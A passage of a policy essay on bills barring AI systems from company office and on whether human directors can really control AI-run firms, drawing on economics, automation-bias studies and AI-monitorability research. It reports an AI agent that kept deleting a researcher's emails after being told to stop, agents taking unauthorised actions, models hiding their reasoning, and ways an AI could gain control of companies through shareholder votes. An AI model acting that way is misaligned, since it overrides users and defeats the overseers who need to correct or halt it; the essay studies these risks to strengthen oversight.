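
The bill probably doesn't cover an LLC with two human managers whose operating agreement requires them to do whatever the AI system decides. The agreement appoints only humans, so there is no purported appointment of an AI system to cancel. A claimant could argue that the system is the real manager because the agreement gives its decisions legal force, but the human managers still hold the office and sign the contracts.

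The duty of oversight offers a better argument against such an agreement, because managers who have promised never to overrule a system can hardly claim to keep it under proper control. If the system injured someone, that promise could help to prove negligence, though the agreement itself would remain in force.

The lock company's board could also keep its human chief executive and adopt every recommendation the AI system makes. The bill would not prohibit this, because the system is an adviser and the directors are free to refuse its advice. The bill contains nothing like the British rule on shadow directors. The directors' existing duty to make decisions with care would matter far more than the new ban.

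The bill therefore works best against the most visible arrangement. It would also block an Ohio version of Delaware's AIC, because that kind of company openly has an AI manager. Ohio would have to amend the ban to allow one.

### Why sponsors want these laws

Sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood now emphasise accountability. Claggett's bill in Ohio aims to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) reports that the sponsor there argued that denying AI personhood keeps people from using AI to avoid accountability.

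This fear is reasonable, but there are ways to address it without banning AI personhood. AI systems cannot be liable under current law, so a company gains nothing by blaming one unless a legislature first makes it a person. The rule in Ohio's bill that makes owners and users responsible for harm does the most for accountability, and a legislature could pass that rule by itself.

The Tennessee bill's sponsors were openly worried about AI executives. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions "AI-powered robots" that companies had appointed as chief executives. But the bill itself does not mention chief executives. It would affect an AI chief executive only if Tennessee's rules on officers required a "person", and it would not stop a company from acting on software's output.

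Some sponsors also have religious reasons. Claggett has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human".

The votes in Idaho and Utah largely followed party lines. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the two bills and 5 against, and 3 Democratic votes for and 34 against. The newer bills, which deal mostly with AI, have had wider support, so barring machines from legal status seems to be less divisive than barring rivers. Tennessee's bill passed by 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 in the two chambers, and a Democrat co-sponsored Wisconsin's Senate bill.

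### Are the bills premature?

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, objects in The Regulatory Review that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Rost suggests requiring legislators to renew the laws after ten years, or to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Most of this criticism concerns clauses that declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, which have little to do with who may run a company.

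A review date would still be useful for a ban on AI systems holding company office, because the case for the ban depends partly on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. But a review date is less urgent than Rost implies, because legislatures can amend ordinary statutes. Wyoming, for example, removed its option for algorithm-managed DAOs a year after creating it.

An objection published in AI Frontiers bears more directly on companies. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them to account. If an AI agent pursuing its own goals harms someone, and no human was careless, the victim may have nobody to sue. If the agent owned money or computing power that it needed for its goals, a court could take some of it away. That threat might make the agent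 more careful, even if it was not conscious and could not feel fear.

If the argument is right, it weakens one of the main objections to AI directors, that they have nothing to lose. An AI director with its own assets could pay for a breach of duty. The Ohio bill would prevent this in two ways, by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving on the board.

But the argument assumes that AI systems would respond predictably to penalties, and AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows whether they would. Fines deter companies through humans who fear prison or angry shareholders. Compensation alone would not require personhood, since an insurer or supplier could pay it.

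Legal rights could also help AI systems gather power. A capable system that could own property, sign contracts and control companies might accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It could also copy itself, so one system might become thousands of legal persons. AI Frontiers concedes the danger but argues that a sufficiently powerful AI might gather power even without legal status.

In discussing crime, LoPucki argued that software can do business much more easily if it has a legal identity. An AI system that controls a company gains many of the same advantages, even if it is not itself a legal person. Anyone worried about AI systems gathering power therefore has good reason to restrict their control of companies, whatever they think about AI personhood.

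AI Frontiers favors narrow bans, such as those on AI systems voting in elections or having access to bank accounts. By the same reasoning, a state could bar AI systems from company office and leave open whether some of them should one day own property or pay damages. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin instead combine the bar on company office with provisions on marriage, property and consciousness.

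## Could a natural-person requirement keep people in control of firms run by AI?

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work of the bicycle-lock company. They choose suppliers, set prices and answer customers, while a few people move boxes. A natural-person requirement would still require all five directors to be human. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, cancel the software contract, stop production or start winding up the company, and no AI system could lawfully outvote them.

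This protection takes little effort to put in place. Many countries already have the rule, so it requires no treaty or new agency. A registrar can check compliance without knowing anything about AI, especially in countries such as Britain that now verify directors' identities. The rule also gives courts a person to question if the company does harm.

But a natural-person requirement determines only who can be a director. A board of people who approve whatever the software proposes fully complies with it. Economists were studying the difference between having power and using it long before anyone announced an AI director.

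### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but often won't if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same thing.

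Their model has a principal, who has the final say, and an agent, who makes recommendations. At the lock company, these would be the board and the AI system. They face several projects that look alike at first, and some are so harmful that neither side would choose a project without knowing more. The board investigates, and with probability *E* it learns what every project is worth. Otherwise it learns nothing. The AI system investigates separately and succeeds with probability *e*.

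An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever the AI system recommends. If only the AI system is informed, it recommends the project that best suits its own objective, and the board approves because the proposal is likely to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The AI system therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the board is informed and *e* is the probability that the AI system is.

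Suppose the directors understand one proposal in twenty well enough to judge it, and the AI system understands nineteen in twenty. Then *E* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.95.

| Who is informed | Probability | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The board (with or without the AI system) | 0.05 | The board |
| Only the AI system | 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 | The AI system |
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 | Nobody, and nothing goes ahead |

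The board has the same legal powers in every row, yet it makes the choice only one time in twenty.

How much this matters depends on how closely the board's aims match the AI system's. If the board's favourite project would earn a profit of *B*, the board can expect α*B* from the AI system's favourite, where α is between 0 and 1. Before the cost of investigating, the board's expected profit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. This is about 86% of *B* when α is 0.9, a good result for a board that decides almost nothing, but about 50% when α is 0.5.

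The formula also shows why directors may stop checking. An informed board gets *B* and an uninformed one expects *e*α*B*, so being informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of *B* if the AI system is informed half the time, but only 14.5% if it is informed 95% of the time. Directors therefore have a sensible reason to pay less attention as the AI system improves, which further increases the system's real authority.

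Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors with many subordinates give each one less attention, and that they check urgent decisions less carefully. They remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it for lack of time. Adding superiors may not help. If several partners share the profit, each gains less from investigating and may leave the work to the others, although under some assumptions about cost, having more people to investigate makes up for this.

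### Where AI systems may not fit the model

The agent in the model is a person with a career and preferences. The model has two main arguments for giving a subordinate formal authority. One is that close supervision discourages people, who have little reason to study a project if the boss will probably overrule them. The other is that people are more willing to take a job that gives them some freedom. Neither argument obviously applies to software, so on this point the model implies that a company loses less by keeping the final say with a human board when the board oversees AI systems than when it oversees human managers.

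A less reassuring difference is that the board in the model has its own way of getting information. At an AI-run firm, the AI system that made a proposal might also write the summary the directors read. OnBoard (2026) surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92% of directors used AI for board work and 63% of boards had no formal policy on it. If the system that summarises a proposal misses the same problems as the system that made it, a director can read for hours and still be unable to judge the proposal.

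The model also assumes that learning is all or nothing and that an uninformed party knows it is uninformed. Real directors can be confident and wrong. In the model, an uninformed agent admits ignorance because a bad project would hurt the agent too. But a language model may write a recommendation just as fluently when it lacks good grounds.

Approving proposals blindly makes sense only if they are good on average. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal may want to keep formal authority over an agent who could sometimes impose very bad decisions. An AI system that is nearly always reliable but very occasionally disastrous would be such an agent. The board's veto is then worth having, but only if somebody recognises when to use it.

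### Thirty-two seconds per decision

Directors also have limited time. Suppose each director spends 90 hours a year on the lock company, and its AI systems make 10,000 decisions a year. A director who reviewed every decision would have about 32 seconds for each. If the five directors divided the decisions equally, they would have nearly three minutes for each, but each director would see only a fifth of them.

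Even this is generous, because boards have other things to do. In a 2026 survey by the software company Board Intelligence, 41% of directors said they spent at least half of their meeting time reviewing past performance, according to Governance Intelligence's *Boards forced to rethink decision-making in the AI era, effectiveness index shows* (2026).

A sensible board would review only the hundred largest decisions, spending 54 minutes on each, and leave the other 9,900 to the software, much as boards already leave small decisions to human managers. That works badly if the harm is spread across many small decisions, as when the software quietly withholds a discount from older customers. Random checks would help only a little. If fifty of the 10,000 decisions were seriously wrong and the directors examined a hundred at random, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing even one of them.

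The companies that build the most advanced AI face the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

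*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the system, tire of repeated requests and begin to approve them by reflex. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to review. This can go on for a long time before anything fails, so a good record is weak evidence that anyone is still checking.

### Gradual disempowerment

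The lock company's directors could in principle slow the software down enough to follow it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they would. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because people would keep handing over decisions for ordinary reasons.

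Competition is the main reason companies might give up strict human oversight. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, firms that insist on such oversight will fall behind rivals that don't. Investors will prefer businesses that can grow by copying software over those that must train people for years. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, leaving fewer people who know enough to supervise it.

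Kulveit and colleagues also point out that economies have served human interests partly because they needed human workers. Workers can strike or refuse to join an industry they consider harmful, and their wages give them influence as customers. A company staffed by AI systems faces much less of that pressure. A natural-person requirement would keep five people on the lock company's board, but it would not preserve the human staff whose cooperation the company once needed. A director who doubted a safety report could no longer ask the human engineer who had tested the lock.

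In their discussion of governments, the same researchers imagine oversight boards that still exist but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. People could lose control of a company in the same way, even if it still held its annual meetings, met its quorum and filed its accounts. No single system would have to disobey, because each could follow its own instructions while the company as a whole gradually stopped doing what people wanted.

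*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a published reply, criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while AI still made expensive mistakes, firms would have good reason to keep human supervisors. This objection is stronger against the prediction that humanity as a whole will lose control than against the narrower worry about boards. Directors can lose real authority as soon as checking AI's decisions usually costs more than it saves, and that may happen long before AI can replace all human work.

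Competition, however, pushes firms to drop human oversight only when it costs more than it saves. In Project Vend's loss-making shop, paying someone to glance at the prices might have been well worth the expense. We can therefore expect firms to keep people where mistakes are frequent and hurt the firm itself, but they have much less reason to do so where mistakes are rare or someone else bears the loss.

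Law can sometimes remove that temptation by binding every competitor. A natural-person requirement does this for board seats, since no company under the same law can gain an advantage by replacing its human directors with AI. But it doesn't control how carefully directors review proposals. A company whose directors spend five minutes on a proposal still moves faster than one whose directors spend five hours, and both obey the rule. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-driven companies to use their wealth to influence the rules themselves, and accept that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

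They do suggest measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. Aghion and Tirole had proposed counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that this count can mislead because a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Near-unanimous votes, such as those on SKAI's board, are therefore hard to interpret.

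### How well do people supervise AI?

In many recent experiments, people did not reliably notice when an AI system was wrong, which makes human directors a weaker safeguard. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes research in which Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI system while answering questions. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the system was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to AI also made people more confident, even though the system gave wrong answers about half the time.

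In one of these experiments, with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that incentives and feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. This gives some support to making directors personally liable, since liability is also an incentive. But participants still accepted most of the faulty advice, and a director may not learn for years, if ever, that a decision was bad. The three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, also used logic puzzles, which are much more clear-cut than business decisions.

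In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to supervising an agent. Thirty-six people oversaw an AI coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed despite a hidden defect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Many had run a check that was too general to reveal the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. The directors of an AI-run firm may likewise ask many questions but not the one that would reveal a problem.

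Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Directors can approve a proposal with a show of hands, but rejecting it may mean another meeting and an argument with management.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether it is safer to have people decide in advance which actions need their approval. Each of 113 people with no professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and could involve spending money, deleting something or reading private information.

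One group approved or refused each action and let through about 40% of the unauthorised ones. An automated reviewer let through roughly 46%. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and let through about 60%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead.

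Boards are now drawing up similar lists. Birchall reports that 49% of directors in the Board Intelligence survey said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, describes the same 49% as discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate to AI, which amounts to the same review. The survey covered just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, Scandinavia and the Middle East. Board Intelligence sells AI tools to boards, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

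A representative of the company told Chandler that boards were mostly unwilling to delegate decisions on mergers, leadership, strategy and crises. Reserving these decisions for directors is sensible because it concentrates their time on a few matters. But a reserved decision is much like one of Yan's "ask" rules. If the directors' only information is the AI system's briefing paper, they may approve the merger it recommends and honestly believe that they made the decision themselves.

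### Are directors likely to do better?

Directors have more experience than most people in these experiments, but some evidence suggests that experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

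Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated advice) and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

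People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. A board that habitually rejected correct advice would keep its real authority but lose some of the benefit of AI.

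None of these studies tested a company board. Like the experts, directors have knowledge and something to lose. But they work part-time, across a whole business, on proposals that other people or systems have prepared, which makes them similar to the less careful participants too. A former engineer on the lock company's board might catch a bad lock design but miss a bad loan. Directors as a group will probably catch some hidden errors, but it would be optimistic to assume that they will catch most of them.

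The task may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

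UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Directors will rarely read this reasoning themselves, but they depend on staff who depend on monitoring software. If the software misses something, the staff and directors will probably miss it too.

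### Who elects the human directors?

Even attentive directors usually keep their seats only as long as a majority of shareholders wants them there. A natural-person requirement restricts who can be a director, but not who or what controls the shareholders.

Suppose an LLC owns 60% of the lock company, and the LLC's operating agreement requires it to follow an AI system's decisions. The AI system could in effect use the LLC's votes to choose all five human directors, perhaps obedient nominees of the kind LoPucki described, and replace any who objected to its plans. An honest director would refuse a harmful instruction, but might be replaced at the next shareholder vote.

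Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and AI Frontiers suggests that somebody could soon test whether AI agents can run a corporation. If such a company bought shares in other companies, those companies could still have entirely human boards. AI could also gain influence without a new type of company. An investment fund could let a program cast its votes, and if many large funds used the same program, it could influence board elections at thousands of companies.

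In most cases there would still be human owners, such as the fund's investors or the people behind the LLC. Whether they could intervene would depend on the contracts between them and the software. Wyoming's law on DAOs deals with human control more directly than any rule about directors, because it lets a court dissolve a DAO that is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. A legislature could apply the same test to any company that holds a large block of shares, or require a named human to cast its votes. That person might rubber-stamp the votes too, but a court could at least ask them to explain how they voted.

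### Extending the rule to officers and other entities

A broader natural-person law could require a human chief executive in every corporation and at least one human manager in every LLC and partnership. This would go further than Ohio's pending bill, which only bars AI systems from office.

Requiring a human executive would do more to keep people in control than requiring a human manager in every small LLC, because an executive has more time. An executive who works 1,800 hours a year could spend almost eleven minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions, about twenty times as long as a part-time director could. But if the law required only that a human hold the title, a company could give it to someone who worked an hour a week. The law would have to require the executive to supervise the AI systems, which is harder to check than whether a human holds the title.

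The lock company would have to pay another salary. Businesses that use one company to manage another, as investment funds often do, would have to appoint individuals and perhaps insure them. A state that acted alone might also lose company registrations to its neighbours. A requirement that covered every kind of entity would be most useful against structures such as Bayern's memberless LLC.

### Limiting the number of seats

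India's limit on how many boards one person can join offers a model. The Companies Act of 2013 generally allows a person to be a director of no more than twenty companies at once, of which at most ten may be public. If each board took 90 hours a year, twenty would take 1,800 hours, about the same as a full-time job. A nominee director of 4,000 companies who worked the same hours could give each company 27 minutes a year.

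A cap on directorships would therefore stop one person from serving as nominee director of a very large number of companies, and a registry that verifies identities could enforce it without judging anyone's work. The cap would inconvenience honest corporate groups, which often appoint the same few employees to many subsidiaries. The 42 trading companies in the Holland case would have needed at least three human directors between them.

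Aghion and Tirole find that some overload of the boss can benefit a company of humans, because subordinates show more initiative when they know the boss is too busy to interfere. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so a cap on the number of board seats each person may hold would do less harm to an AI-run firm in this respect. Aghion and Tirole also report a view among legal scholars that directors should face more liability if they are involved in fewer activities. A legislature that capped board seats could reasonably expect more from directors.

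Still, directors may not use the time a cap gives them. A cap also doesn't limit the number of decisions within each company. The director in the 32-second example could sit only on the lock company's board.

### Giving directors better information

Delaware already lets directors inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to their position. But an AI supplier may hold the relevant logs, and a director who spends 90 hours a year on the role cannot learn much from a raw record of 10,000 decisions. A stronger right would let directors get records from the supplier, question the people who configured the system, and hire an independent reviewer at the company's expense.

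This would address the weakness in the model because it would make the board more likely to be informed. It could also help a board that remains uninformed. In one variation by Aghion and Tirole, a principal who fears a harmful project refuses to approve anything until the agent supplies evidence that rules it out. The lock company's directors could likewise refuse to close a workshop until they had seen independently verified delivery times and repair costs.

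Separate verification is important because, according to Help Net Security, reviewers of AI-written code tend to accept the explanation the agent sends with it. The board should therefore see at least some of the evidence before it reads the system's own account. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggests making hidden failures visible. An alarm that sounds whenever the software sells below cost would probably help a busy director more than another fifty pages of analysis.

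The company would have to pay for the reviewer and wait for the answer, and the supplier might object that its logs contain trade secrets. If the reviewer is itself an AI system, it may share the first system's errors. The right would also become less useful if models continue to show less of their reasoning, though records of what a system bought, sold and signed would still help.

### Testing the power to stop

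A board's most basic power over an AI system is to switch it off, but directors who have the legal right to do so may not be able to. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. At the lock company, the directors may not know who holds the passwords, which other systems depend on the software, or whether orders already sent will still go through.

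Help Net Security notes that AI developers' published safety frameworks do not name the person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, though somebody inside each company may well have it. The analysis also found a named role that can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw it.

A board will shut down an AI system less often if doing so is expensive. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets a subordinate begin a project and can reverse it later at a cost. The superior intervenes only when the loss from continuing is greater than that cost. If shutting down the AI system would cost the lock company $200,000 in missed orders, its directors will sensibly tolerate any problem that looks smaller. If trained staff could take over the ordering for a day and reduce the cost to $10,000, the directors could sensibly act on much weaker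 suspicions.

A law could require a company to name the people who can halt its AI systems, rehearse a shutdown every year and report how long it took. An inspector could verify a rehearsal more easily than a director's state of mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output and need to supervise it while it works. The power to halt the systems should therefore belong to someone on duty as well as to a board that meets every few months.

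This is probably the most useful of the changes, because directors can stop a system they do not fully understand. Competition would also erode it faster than the others. The company would have to keep paying people who know how to buy steel and price a lock, even in years when the software made no serious mistake. A rival without such staff would have lower costs until something went wrong. A legislature could limit the burden by applying the duty only to larger companies and those whose AI systems could seriously harm outsiders, and by binding every company that does business in its territory, wherever it is registered.
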